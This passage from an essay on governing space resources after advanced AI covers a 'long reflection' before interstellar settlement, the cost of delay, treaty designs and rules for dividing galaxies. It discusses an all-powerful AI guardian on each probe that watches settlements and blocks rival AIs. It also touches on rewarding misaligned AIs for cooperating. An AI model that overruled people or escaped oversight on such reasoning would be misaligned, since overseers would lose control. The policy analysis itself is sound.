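During this period, people could still trade, govern themselves and do science, but they would avoid steps that nobody could later reverse. The standard example is settling other stars. Unlike a bad law on Earth, which can be repealed within a few years, a fast probe soon becomes impossible to recall, and what it builds could affect far more lives than Earth has ever held.

The essay *For A Deep Reflection* argues from history. Settlers who left for other stars a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, settlers sixty years ago might have taken segregation, and settlers today might take factory farming. Many people in each of these societies thought its morals were basically sound, so our own confidence is poor evidence that we have stopped making such mistakes.

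Even people with good intentions could do great harm by following the wrong theory of population ethics. Totalism, a leading theory, measures how good a population is by adding up everyone's welfare. Critical-level views first subtract a fixed threshold from each person's welfare. Suppose that settlers create a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, and that the threshold is 3. This population has a value of plus one trillion under totalism and minus two trillion under the critical-level view. If the critical-level view is correct, settlers who followed totalism could fill a galaxy with people it would have been better not to create.

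*For A Deep Reflection* adds that reflection can be useful even if morality is not objective. Someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible would do well to think first, whether or not beauty is objective. One reader replied that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against experience, in ethics as elsewhere. The reader would prefer to reflect while expanding. This is a reasonable argument for trying out different ways of living, but people can do that without leaving the solar system.

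Kao, a researcher on political economy, suggests that settlers could reflect during the journey, since it will take thousands or millions of years. This would help them decide how to live on arrival, but it would not help anyone who stayed behind, because the travellers would already have claimed the destination. Small robotic probes might also carry no one who could reflect.

### How long people would need

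Estimates of how long the reflection would take have fallen sharply since 2018, when MacAskill spoke of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. *For A Deep Reflection* says AI could make more progress in a few years than people could in a thousand. Some researchers now take seriously the idea that weeks or months would be enough.

Stefan Torges disputes this in *How long is the long reflection?*, an essay in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* (2026). He distinguishes learning (forming more accurate beliefs) from becoming (changing what one values). AI can speed up learning enormously by producing evidence and arguments in parallel. People would take longer to understand the results, but they could choose to trust a system that had repeatedly been right.

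Becoming a person with different values is harder to speed up. Suppose an AI simulates a person thinking for a thousand years and reports that she would end up wanting to fill the universe with a particular crystalline structure. The report would not make her want this now. Another simulation that used a different way of reflecting might reach a different answer, and she would still have to decide which one to trust. Torges thinks values change only through experience and practice, which take about as long as they always have. In his view, people could finish reflecting in months only by handing nearly all of the reflection to AI, and they would then have to live in a world built on values they did not share.

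The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends something close to this in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, which proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Torges's example is a good reason to hesitate, because a system that met all these conditions could still reach conclusions its users found repellent.

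For space, the distinction suggests that some questions could be decided sooner than others. AI might quickly settle questions that depend on learning, such as whether an experiment could trigger vacuum decay or how far a probe can travel without hitting dust. What people should do with a billion galaxies depends much more on becoming. Governments might therefore be ready to write safety rules for expansion long before they are ready to decide its purpose.

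### What waiting would cost

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so every year some galaxies pass permanently beyond the reach of anything that leaves Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how many. A beam of light that left today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years, or about 20 billion galaxies. The radius of this sphere shrinks by about one light-year per year, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the share lost each year is about

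3 × 1 / 16.5 billion = 1 part in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Waiting 1,000 years would therefore lose about one part in 5 million, or 3,000 to 4,000 galaxies depending on the rounding. The table includes this figure and one for 10,000 years alongside Ord's own estimates.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
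| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies, but Ord finds that delay reduces the number they could reach by nearly the same proportion at any speed above 2 per cent of light speed. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its 54 closest companions together, so they do not drift apart. These figures assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

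Bostrom considered a different loss, the energy from stars that goes unused. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the galaxies nearest to ours would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives if advanced computers could run human minds, or more than 10¹³ fewer if people remained biological. At the higher rate, a thousand-year delay would mean more than 10³⁹ fewer lives.

Bostrom calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This fits a future that lasts at least a billion years, since 10 million is 1 per cent of a billion. A 1,000-year delay for reflection is a millionth of a billion years, so a utilitarian should accept it if they expect reflection to raise the future's value by more than about a millionth.

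The larger drawback is what might go wrong in the meantime. If humanity faced a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction each year, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying out during the thousand years. That is about 10,000 times the proportion lost by leaving the stars unused. Ord notes that a civilisation spread over many stars would be much harder to destroy, so waiting on Earth could be dangerous. He therefore places existential security before the reflection. This order is a serious problem for people who doubt that humanity can become safe without expanding.

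People with different values would also lose a lot from delay. Bostrom considers a person-affecting utilitarian, who cares about people who exist or will exist anyway but sees no loss in others never being born. If advanced technology could let people now alive share in the benefits of space, this utilitarian would want it to arrive before those people died. A wait of 1,000 years would be far too long unless medicine could keep them alive. Someone who discounted the future by 1 per cent a year would value a benefit in 1,000 years at less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit today.

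Others would object to waiting even if it lost no galaxies. A government that expected to win a race for space would give up its lead by waiting. A religious or political movement that was already certain of its values would gain nothing from reflection and might lose the argument. They might agree to wait a year, but they would have good reason to resist a process that could end in a decision against them.

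### What a reservation would allow

People could use some of the resources in space while they reflect. The solar farms described earlier supply more than a billion times today's energy but use only 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output. An agreement could allow that much and keep the rest in reserve. MacAskill's essay for Forethought lists several kinds of rule, and later writers have suggested releasing space resources in stages. The table compares these proposals.

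| Proposal | What people could do meanwhile | What starts or ends the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain types or amounts of resource | Anything outside the ban | Starts at once and ends if the rule changes | Treaty members, or a leading country for its own companies |
| Multilateral approval | Whatever other states have approved | Each application | The approving states |
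| If-then rule | Anything, until the trigger | An intelligence explosion, or a space economy 1% the size of Earth's | Not specified |
| Interstellar clause | Use of the solar system, and perhaps scientific trips beyond it | An international agreement on expansion | States jointly |
| Law that expires | Whatever the law permits | A date, or a set amount of computation | Whoever has the power to renew it |
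| Release by percentage | Use of the first 10% | Dates a century and a millennium away, with more to follow | Not specified |
| Release by distance | Use of everything within 1,000 light-years | Each later release | A future competition or civic process |

The simplest design is a ban on some resources. It could limit the number of objects in orbit, prohibit use of the rest of the solar system, or prohibit only the use of what lies beyond it. The United States could begin alone by restricting its own companies, setting a precedent for others. MacAskill argues that an early agreement not to seize the solar system's resources would also reduce the maximum size of an industrial explosion by a factor of about a billion, giving governments more time to respond.

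Requiring approval is more flexible, because states could allow a useful project without opening all space resources to everyone. But if approval had to be unanimous, one state could block a harmless mine or demand payment for its vote. If a simple majority were enough, a rich first mover might buy the support it needed. MacAskill also mentions weaker options, such as informal norms and non-binding agreements, which would be easier to reach but also easier to ignore.

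If-then rules could appeal to governments that think rapid expansion is unlikely, since the rules would restrict nothing until that expansion began. Suppose a rule is triggered when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. If the space economy then doubled every year while Earth's stayed the same, it would catch up in 6.6 years, because 2^6.6 is about 100. If it doubled every month, governments would have less than seven months before it overtook Earth's.

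The trigger also needs a careful definition. Broad industry estimates of the space economy, which include satellite television and navigation devices, already exceeded half a per cent of world output in 2024. On that measure, the rule might take effect because people had bought more receivers. A measure of the power collected or the mass mined beyond Earth would better match MacAskill's concern. An intelligence explosion would be even harder to certify, because the company with the most to lose from the restriction would probably be the first to notice it. The Moon Agreement's trigger has a similar weakness.

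The interstellar clause might be the easiest to adopt. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or claims to what lies there, conditional on international agreement. Nobody now earns money from other stars, and MacAskill thinks an advocate could add such a clause to a new law with little opposition. He points out that the Outer Space Treaty treats "other celestial bodies" almost as an afterthought to the Moon, although they contain vastly more resources. A minor clause could likewise become the most important part of a new law.

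MacAskill would consider an exception for trips that inspectors had verified as scientific. But the smallest replicator in Armstrong and Sandberg's study weighs 30 grams, so it could be hidden in an ordinary research probe. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware and software before launch.

Laws that expire unless renewed are meant to prevent one generation from binding all later ones. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. MacAskill suggests 20 years for major new laws, or a limit based on how much computation people and AI systems have done. A computation-based limit makes sense if AI greatly speeds up events, because 20 years would then be far too long between reviews.

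When a mining permit expires, the resource goes back into the reserve, but if a ban on mining expires, anyone can start to mine. Anyone who wanted to mine first would therefore only have to block the ban's renewal. A safer design would make permits temporary and keep the ban in force until states agreed to replace it, although that gives up part of what Jefferson wanted.

### Releasing space in stages

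In its space supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project raises the possibility of distributing 10 per cent of space resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. Some people could settle space immediately, while later generations could use what they had learned to decide how to distribute the rest.

If each wait after the first century were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth and last release would come after 10 billion years. By Ord's figures, about 80 per cent of the galaxies in that release and about 20 per cent of those in the ninth would already be out of reach. The plan would lose roughly a tenth of all reachable galaxies, almost entirely from the last two releases. Its designers could avoid most of the loss by stopping after a million years or by releasing the most distant galaxies first, since these become unreachable soonest.

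A critic of the plan proposes working outwards instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, and then release further shells, each 1,000 light-years thick. A future competition or civic process would assign each shell, so people could correct mistakes between rounds. The first shell contains roughly 10 million stars, about a ten-thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2,500 shells away.

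How much this design would lose depends on the schedule, which the critic doesn't specify. Opening one shell every 1,000 years would move the boundary outwards at the speed of light, so it would hardly slow down settlers who set out from the edge of the last shell. At one shell every 10,000 years, more than nine-tenths of the galaxies now within reach would be out of reach before their shells opened. One advantage of opening the nearest shells first, rather than releasing distant galaxies first, is that the early settlements would be close enough for people on Earth to learn from them.

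Both plans need a way to stop the first recipients from taking the rest. Anyone who received 10 per cent of space would have a century to build the ships, launchers and weapons to seize more. A staged release therefore needs enforcement that grows stronger as the recipients become richer.

### The incentive to break the agreement

Countries that agree to wait face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would rather have everyone wait than race, but each would do best by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. MacAskill discusses this problem for agreements to slow down AI. A country might hope to overtake its rival before the rival noticed.

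He is cautiously optimistic because leaders who already have power have little wish to risk it for explosive growth, and because espionage would make a large breach hard to hide. He therefore expects the dilemma to repeat, which makes cooperation easier because a country that cheats in one round can be punished in the next. For example, the United States could promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and China could do the same for as long as the United States kept its promise.

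How reliably would a breach have to be caught? Suppose two countries each expect half of the reserve if both wait. A country that breaks the agreement either succeeds and takes everything, with probability *q*, or is caught and ends up with 30 per cent. If it values every galaxy equally, it will cheat when

*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.5,

which means when its chance of success is above 29 per cent. If it values a share *s* at √*s*, as in the earlier example of a deal behind a veil of ignorance, it needs a chance above 35 per cent. Inspectors would thus have to catch somewhere between 65 and 71 per cent of attempts. If a country that was caught could still keep its half, any chance of success would make cheating worthwhile.

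Repeated interaction would be much less effective at enforcing an agreement on launches to other stars, because there might not be a second round. A country with large enough solar farms could launch probes to billions of galaxies within days. Rivals who discovered this a month later could punish the country, but without faster probes they could not reach the galaxies first. A ban on launches alone would leave too little time to respond, so an agreement would also have to limit the launchers and the self-replicating machinery, which would take longer to build and be easier to see.

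### An AI guardian on every probe

Forethought proposes putting a "nightwatchman" on every interstellar probe, for use after the waiting period ends. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. A government on Earth can do this by punishing offenders, but punishment sent between galaxies would arrive millions of years too late, and distant neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences instead. The proposal therefore places the enforcer in each settlement from the start.

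The guardian would have enough power to overrule everyone else in its star system. It would monitor industrial growth and prevent anyone from building a rival AI that could defeat it. It would stop probes from leaving if they didn't carry a copy of the guardian or if they broke rules against wasteful racing. It would also block attempts to destroy the universe or cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Neighbours might be unable to stop settlers from doing these things, even if settlers could easily defend their own star.

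Guardians could also collect taxes for public goods and enforce contracts. In one example, Earl on Earth agrees to create intensely happy minds, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheated, Earl would find out only after keeping his side of the deal for about 2 million years. A guardian in each place could check from the start that both were complying, so they could safely make the deal.

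Forethought proposes delaying the probes until people have settled the rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits, so that the designers know which dangers to guard against. The guardians would still accept later changes from legitimate authorities, such as a new prohibition that everyone had voted for. These changes could travel no faster than light, so people could revise the rules only very slowly. Ord estimates that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before the expansion of the universe separated them.

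One of the three main objections acknowledged in the proposal is that a bad set of rules could become permanent. Rules that were too broad and hard to change might prevent moral progress, while rules that were too narrow or easy to change would let dangerous people get around them. According to the proposal, its plan might be close to the minimum lock-in that could prevent catastrophe.

A shared design flaw could also affect every settlement at once. Using different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. If each design had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere would mean a 1 per cent chance that every guardian was unsafe, while using 100 designs would mean a 63 per cent chance that at least one guardian was. A single unguarded system might be enough to start a disaster that spread everywhere.

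Finally, the guardians would need extensive surveillance, possibly of every large industrial site in a star system. Some people would consider such a future worse even if nobody misused the information. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had isolated the galaxies, which Ord expects in about 150 billion years. After that, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer reach the others, but nothing would prevent a settlement from creating terrible suffering within its own borders, and most of the lives ever lived might come in this period.

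The paper opposes giving any present government this much power. Its support for the plan probably depends on strong guarantees that a guardian would enforce only the narrow set of rules. No such guarantees exist for today's AI systems, so the proposal is another reason to wait rather than a way to start expanding soon.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes using a guardian much earlier, at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China to avoid a race to superintelligence. It assumes that developers have basically learned how to make AI trustworthy. Such a guardian could also enforce a ban on launches out of the solar system, but the two countries would have to agree on its rules quickly, before the reflection that Forethought wants.

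### Whether a reservation would become permanent

Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that a society would need an extremely intrusive world government to avoid irreversible change. Most such changes build up from many small choices about work, family, technology and belief, rather than from a single dramatic decision. Together, these choices can transform a society within a few decades, and nobody would accept the sacrifices needed to reverse the change. Preventing this for centuries would require much more control than preventing nuclear war.

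Hanson also thinks people would get used to a world that changed very little, and that many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Defenders of the long reflection reply that even this might be better than extinction, or than competition that slowly removed everything people value. That is a fair comparison if those are the only alternatives, but a short delay before a well-planned expansion would be better than all three.

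The objection is strongest against a reflection that tries to prevent every irreversible change. A reservation limited to space is much narrower, since people would be free to remake their societies as long as they did not send settlers or probes to other stars. At first, only a few governments and companies would be able to build the launchers, and inspectors could watch them. As the technology became cheaper and smaller, inspectors might have to watch every advanced workshop in the solar system, so the reservation could move closer to the kind of government Hanson describes the longer it lasted.

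According to *Long reflection*, Felix Stocker and Hanson have raised a related problem. To make humanity safe enough to reflect, people would have to make large and perhaps permanent decisions about global government, human enhancement and expansion into space, which are among the decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. An authority strong enough to keep everyone else from using space resources could also take them for itself.

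Making the reservation temporary would reduce this danger, but it might end too soon. A thousand-year reservation that came up for renewal every 20 years would have to survive 50 votes. If each vote had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the reservation would have about an 8 per cent chance of lasting the thousand years. Even at 99 per cent, the chance would be only about 60 per cent. If renewal were automatic and ending the reservation required near-unanimity, it would probably last, but a minority could prevent people from ever using the reserved resources.

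A possible compromise is to agree at the start on a final date for the reflection and a method for dividing the reserve among people who still disagree by then. Groups that feared an endless delay would have less reason to break away, and nobody could gain the whole reserve by holding out. But the first generation would have to choose the method of division before reflecting, and it would need to make the result acceptable to countries that might otherwise take their share by force.

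## Proposals for dividing space resources

Reserving space resources postpones the question of who gets what until the reservation ends. The answer may matter sooner, because what people expect to receive affects how they behave. Philosophers and forecasters have suggested several principles of division. These differ on how much people alive today should receive, and differ even more on the shares of people not yet born and of digital minds (AI systems or copies of human minds that might have interests of their own).

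### First possession

John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people come to own unowned things by working on them, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. On this view, a company that mined an asteroid could keep the metal, because there are millions of other asteroids.

It is unclear how much someone can claim by doing a small amount of work. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who cleared a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. The same question would arise if someone sent a 30-gram replicator to another galaxy. Locke considered the turf his servant had cut to be his own, so he might have said that a robot's owner owns everything the robot mines, even if the robot has a mind.

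Locke's condition gives latecomers little protection when industry grows quickly. Suppose a company has used 1 per cent of the metal in the asteroids, and the total it has used doubles every year. The metal will run out in less than seven years, even though the company seems to have left plenty for everyone now. Half of the metal will still be unused one year before it runs out.

A stricter reading would instead rule out every claim. If nobody may take the last asteroid, then whoever took the one before it left others with nothing they could take, so that was wrong too. Nozick pointed out that the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, including the first. He settled for a weaker condition, that taking a thing must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. A first mover could meet this condition by selling cheap metal to Earth and still keep nearly all the gains. First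 possession also encourages the kind of wasteful race that Hanson and Dai describe.

### Equal shares

The simplest alternative is to give everyone the same amount. Spacecraft could reach about 10 billion galaxies by Forethought's estimate, and about 8 billion people are alive, so each person would get

10 billion ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 galaxies,

or about 125 billion stars. Ord's upper limit of 20 billion galaxies would double this. Nearer resources would go less far but would still be enormous. Each person could have about 12 stars in the Milky Way, and an equal share of the Sun's output would be about 2,500 times the energy that all of humanity produces now.

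Galaxies vary greatly in size and distance, so giving each person one would not be fair. In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people dividing a desert island. Each gets the same number of clamshells and bids for the island's resources until nobody would prefer another person's bundle. If everyone got an equal amount of a similar currency for space, someone who wanted a small galaxy close to home could outbid people who would rather have a large one far away.

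Equal division also needs a rule about who counts and when. Suppose that *n* people are due to share the galaxies in 2100, and that one of them first makes *k* copies of herself. She and her copies will receive a fraction

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + *k*)

of the total. If *n* is 8 billion, she can get just over half by making 8 billion copies, and 90 per cent by making 72 billion. Copying a digital mind might take only minutes, so the winner would be whoever owned the most computers.

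Ordinary reproduction has the same effect more slowly. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every generation, while the rest of the population stayed the same size, the group would make up half of humanity after ten generations, or about 300 years. A plan that released space resources in stages and recounted the population each time would give such a group a larger share at each stage.

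A reader raised the cloning problem in response to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a July 2026 essay whose author favours keeping later rounds of allocation open. The author suggested counting all the clones of one person as a single person. That would stop people from gaining extra shares through exact copies, but someone could make a billion slightly different minds instead. It could also be unfair to the clones. Two that had lived apart for a thousand years would have different memories, friends and plans, and giving them a single share to split would be strange.

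Limiting shares to people who existed on a fixed date would remove any gain from making copies later, but it would exclude everyone created afterwards. The date would have to be in the past, since announcing a future one would start a rush to create people before it. Alternatively, shares could pass from parents to children and from originals to copies, so anyone who made a thousand copies would only divide their own share among them. The descendants of large families would then be poorer through no fault of their own. No rule can let anyone create new minds freely, give each new mind an equal share, and also keep existing shares from shrinking.

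### Existing wealth and bargaining power

If no one decides how to divide space resources, the division would probably follow wealth. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, lists the conditions under which today's investors would end up owning galaxies. Robots must do all the work, so that nearly all income goes to their owners. Governments must redistribute little of that income and respect property claims of any size indefinitely, and people must be able to invest sensibly when machines are far smarter than they are. Under these conditions, inequality would grow without limit, and the most patient investors would own almost everything.

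The poorer half of the world's population has about 2 per cent of its wealth. If galaxies were divided in proportion to current wealth, these 4 billion people would share 200 million galaxies, or one for every 20 people. Each person would get about 5 billion stars, which could make them unimaginably rich by present standards but would be a twenty-fifth of an equal share.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the fear that anyone who has no capital when AI takes over the economy will stay relatively poor forever. Democracies now redistribute partly out of self-interest, because a strong country needs an educated and fairly free workforce. A government whose robots did all the work would no longer have this reason to redistribute.

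Bargaining power depends on military strength as well as wealth, so a country with a large army and a weak economy can still demand a share. *Carving Up the Future* gives the precedent of Spain and Portugal, which agreed on a line dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps of the new lands, and Columbus insisted until his death that he had reached Asia. Neither country consulted the people who lived there. France, England and the Netherlands had no part in the deal either, and they ignored it once they had enough ships. A division based on power may last only as long as the balance of power behind it, unless the winners can fortify what they get, as they probably could between galaxies.

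### Auctions with shared proceeds

A world authority could also sell the galaxies to the highest bidders and divide the money equally. The buyers who cared most about distant space would get it, and everyone else would get money to spend on Earth.

The weakness of an early auction is that bidders can pay only with what they already have. The world's total wealth is roughly $500 trillion. If bidders spent 1 per cent of it on 10 billion galaxies, the average price would be $500 a galaxy, and each person would receive $625. Even if bidders spent everything, each person would receive only about $62,500. The recent bid for American seabed was 19 cents an acre, which shows how cheap a resource can be when hardly anyone is ready to use it.

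An auction held after decades of very fast growth would raise far more. The seller could also ask for a share of each galaxy's future output instead of cash, although this would be hard to collect from a billion light-years away. To include people born later, the authority could put the money in a permanent fund. Alaska's permanent fund, which is built from oil revenue, pays a yearly dividend to every eligible resident, including children. Each new resident dilutes the payment, so a fund that paid digital minds would face the copying problem again.

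### Votes and moral procedures

People could vote on how to use space instead of dividing it into private property. A vote is easy to understand and gives everyone alive some influence, but 51 per cent of voters could take everything from the other 49. Voters might therefore want to agree on guaranteed minimum shares first.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one participant recommended coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and acts where their conclusions agree. Another participant said that people often object to being bound by a future self who has thought for a thousand years and become alien to them. He suggested that the AI instead ask what this future self would do to help the present one, and act only where many simulated versions agreed.

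A reader asked why the delegates in *AI 2040* negotiate a treaty about the galaxies before using their superintelligent assistants to solve moral philosophy. One of the scenario's authors replied that using AI this way was basically the right move, but that they had wanted to show concretely what the result might look like. The same author conceded that making AI good at philosophy may be very difficult. If so, relying on AI to settle moral questions would only hide the choice of values in the AI's design.

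The table shows how each principle would treat those who have no say in choosing it.

| Principle | Future people | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| First possession | Get what earlier owners leave them | Own what they build if the law lets them own anything |
| Equal shares | Get a share if the register stays open or shares pass down | Get a share if they count as people |
| Wealth or bargaining power | Depend on inheritance | Get what they can earn or threaten to take |
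| Auction with shared proceeds | Get a dividend if there is a permanent fund | Can bid if they can hold money |
| Vote | Have no vote before they exist | Have a vote if present voters grant one |
| Moral procedure | Get the weight its designers or its reasoning gives them | Get the weight its designers or its reasoning gives them |

### The scheme in *AI 2040*

The epilogue of *AI 2040* and its Space Governance Supplement combine several of these principles. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, people receive claims to space resources and can then trade them for assets on Earth. Some people buy up others' galaxies. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone may sell, but calls even this somewhat paternalistic.

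Every owner has to respect certain universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture, but these are hard to specify. According to readers who quote the supplement, defining torture precisely might take considerable reflection by advanced AI. People would have to decide, for instance, which experiences are bad for a digital mind and whether a bad experience is acceptable if it is necessary for a very good life. *Carving Up the Future* proposes starting now with a list of outcomes that nearly everyone would reject, such as immortal sadistic dictators or minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

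One plan in the epilogue sets aside 10 per cent of resources, or a billion galaxies, for people who behaved altruistically. If a million people qualified, each would get a thousand galaxies, and the remaining 9 billion galaxies would still provide slightly more than one for everyone alive. The critic doubts this would work, because people who fear permanent poverty will try to get rich rather than behave altruistically in the hope of a reward. They might also learn to satisfy the judges without helping anyone. Keeping the criteria secret would make this harder but would also weaken the incentive to do the right things.

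The scenario also includes deals in which people reward misaligned AIs for cooperating. When a reader asked why aligned AIs should get nothing, a member of the team replied that they should be rewarded as well, and that many cases would fall between the two. Another reader thought an aligned AI would mostly want what people already want, so helping people would be its reward. That may be true of an AI with no interests of its own, but if an AI did have its own interests, its owners would still have a motive to believe it.

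### Whether owners should be able to sell

One critic of *AI 2040* accepts nearly all of it and would be grateful for the future it describes, but objects to the epilogue's view that a permanent underclass, rich by 2026 standards, is worth tolerating to get that future. Someone who owned a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone who owned one. People soon tire of larger mansions, but someone who could live for as long as their energy lasted might want every extra year. The critic concludes that the poor would die about a thousand times sooner than the rich because of how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

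This argument depends on valuing extremely distant years almost as much as near ones. The stars in one galaxy will release enough energy to run a 100-watt body for about 10⁴⁵ years, if anyone could store it. Many people would find it hard to care whether they had 10⁴⁵ years or 10⁴⁸. A commenter raised the more practical worry that property is power and the rich would use it to take more, for instance by paying for favourable laws. The critic agreed that this could happen. If it did, even the owners of one galaxy might lose it.

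To prevent concentration, the critic would make the shares inalienable. Owners could not sell them, borrow against them or sign thousand-year leases. The law in most countries already bars people from selling their organs, and Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security benefits.

The critic compares tradable claims to Russia's voucher privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave ordinary Russians vouchers for shares in state companies, many people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The comparison is only partly fair, because many of the most valuable companies went to well-connected bankers through a separate scheme in 1995. Banks lent the government money and then acquired the shares it had pledged as collateral, often in rigged auctions. A ban on selling vouchers would not have stopped that. Anyone dividing space resources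 would also have to watch closely the assets that are not distributed to the public.

Russians also sold during a severe economic crisis. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the yearly dividend paid to each citizen reaches $1.6 million by 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten, so hardly anyone would need to sell their claims to cover living expenses. One reader of the scenario doubted that there would be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. Some people would keep their claims for personal reasons, such as wanting to be worshipped by new forms of life.

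People might sell their claims to distant space because they do not care about it. Light from a galaxy a billion light-years away takes a billion years to arrive, so someone who sells a claim to that galaxy to buy a better house this year will not miss it. The few people who do care about distant space could then buy most of it. Whether this is a problem depends on why inequality matters. The sellers would not feel poor, but a small group would decide what happens in most of the universe.

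Inalienable shares have drawbacks too. Many distant galaxies might lie idle if their owners couldn't sell them. The critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for a galaxy, even if they only mine it and send the output home. That would work for nearby stars, but a round trip to Andromeda takes at least 5 million years. A ban on sales would also be hard to enforce, because an owner could keep the title and promise to follow a buyer's instructions, which would give the buyer de facto control.

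People might trade claims on space resources before they receive any. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of Annie and Bob, who don't know whether the stars will ever be auctioned to private buyers. Bob dislikes risk more than Annie. He promises her part of his gains if the auction happens, and she guarantees him a minimum income if it doesn't. Both prefer this to no deal, although courts might not enforce a contract over income that doesn't exist yet. If many people made such deals, the stars would end up with the people most willing to take risks, and a ban on later sales would come too late to prevent this.

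A compromise would let owners swap one galaxy for another of similar value, or lease their shares for limited periods, but not sell them outright. The critic favours both inalienable shares and staged release, neither of which takes wealth from people who already have it. The critic thinks taking such wealth will remain politically impossible. A commenter was more hopeful about redistribution, arguing that people now defend inequality because it rewards work and because they hope to become rich themselves, and that neither reason would survive if AI did all the work.

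### What owners might do with their shares

Equal shares would give a great deal of space to people with terrible plans for it. If one person in a thousand wanted to do something cruel that the universal rules did not clearly forbid, those people would together control 10 million galaxies.

In the AI Futures Project discussion, a reader worried about giving large parts of the universe to fanatics, religious or secular. Another participant answered that people had once fought constant wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most alternatives. The participant suggested adding a right to leave any settlement and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years.

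Dai questioned this last point. Believers could ask their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and the practice could spread without anyone planning it as people competed to show their loyalty. The other participant expected only a small share of space to go this way and suggested that a global rule could require people to understand what they were giving up before making a permanent commitment.

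The first reader was still unconvinced, and cited what happened to Afghan women after American forces left as an example of what a live-and-let-live approach can permit. The reader preferred to let an aligned superintelligence decide, but admitted that this was less politically feasible. It would require people to trust one system with everything, whereas a bad owner could ruin only what they owned. A right to leave would help adults who knew that other places existed, but would do little for a digital mind whose creator had designed it never to want to leave.

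### The incentive to grab first

The supplement itself warns against dividing space by bargaining power. According to the critic, it says that people who expect such a division will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic thinks the epilogue creates the same incentive by letting people convert wealth from before AGI into claims on galaxies. Jokes about escaping the "permanent underclass" are already common, and the critic sees them as a sign that some people have started to behave this way. People who think they have little time left to secure a share have a reason to take reckless bets and to oppose any safety measure that would delay their gains.

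A simple example shows how strong this incentive could be. Two equally large companies expect to divide space in proportion to their size when superintelligence arrives. Each can skip a six-month safety test. If a company's size doubles every six months, one that skips the test while its rival does not will be twice as large, and will get two-thirds of the total instead of half. Suppose that skipping the test adds a risk *r* of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A company that values every galaxy equally will skip it if

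(2/3)(1 − *r*) > 1/2,

which means whenever the risk is below 25 per cent. If its rival has already skipped the test, it will accept a risk of up to 33 per cent to avoid falling behind.

With a risk of 20 per cent, both companies would therefore skip the test. They would still be equal in size. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 64 per cent, and each company can expect 32 per cent of the total instead of 50.

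Fixing the shares in advance removes the reward for skipping the test. The shares could be equal, based on a past census, or they could be based on wealth at a past date, which would be much less fair. But this works only if the companies believe the division will hold. If they expect the strongest party to reopen the deal, they will still try to become that party.

### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

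Countries might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of the veil of ignorance. Forethought gives an example in which the gain from a deal is much larger. The United States and China each start with 10 units of resources, and a race would leave the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

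A country with probability *p* of winning would then prefer any guaranteed amount above 10,000^*p* over racing. At even odds, that threshold is 100 units. An equal split gives each country 5,000, fifty times as much. Both countries prefer the equal split to the race as long as each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning.

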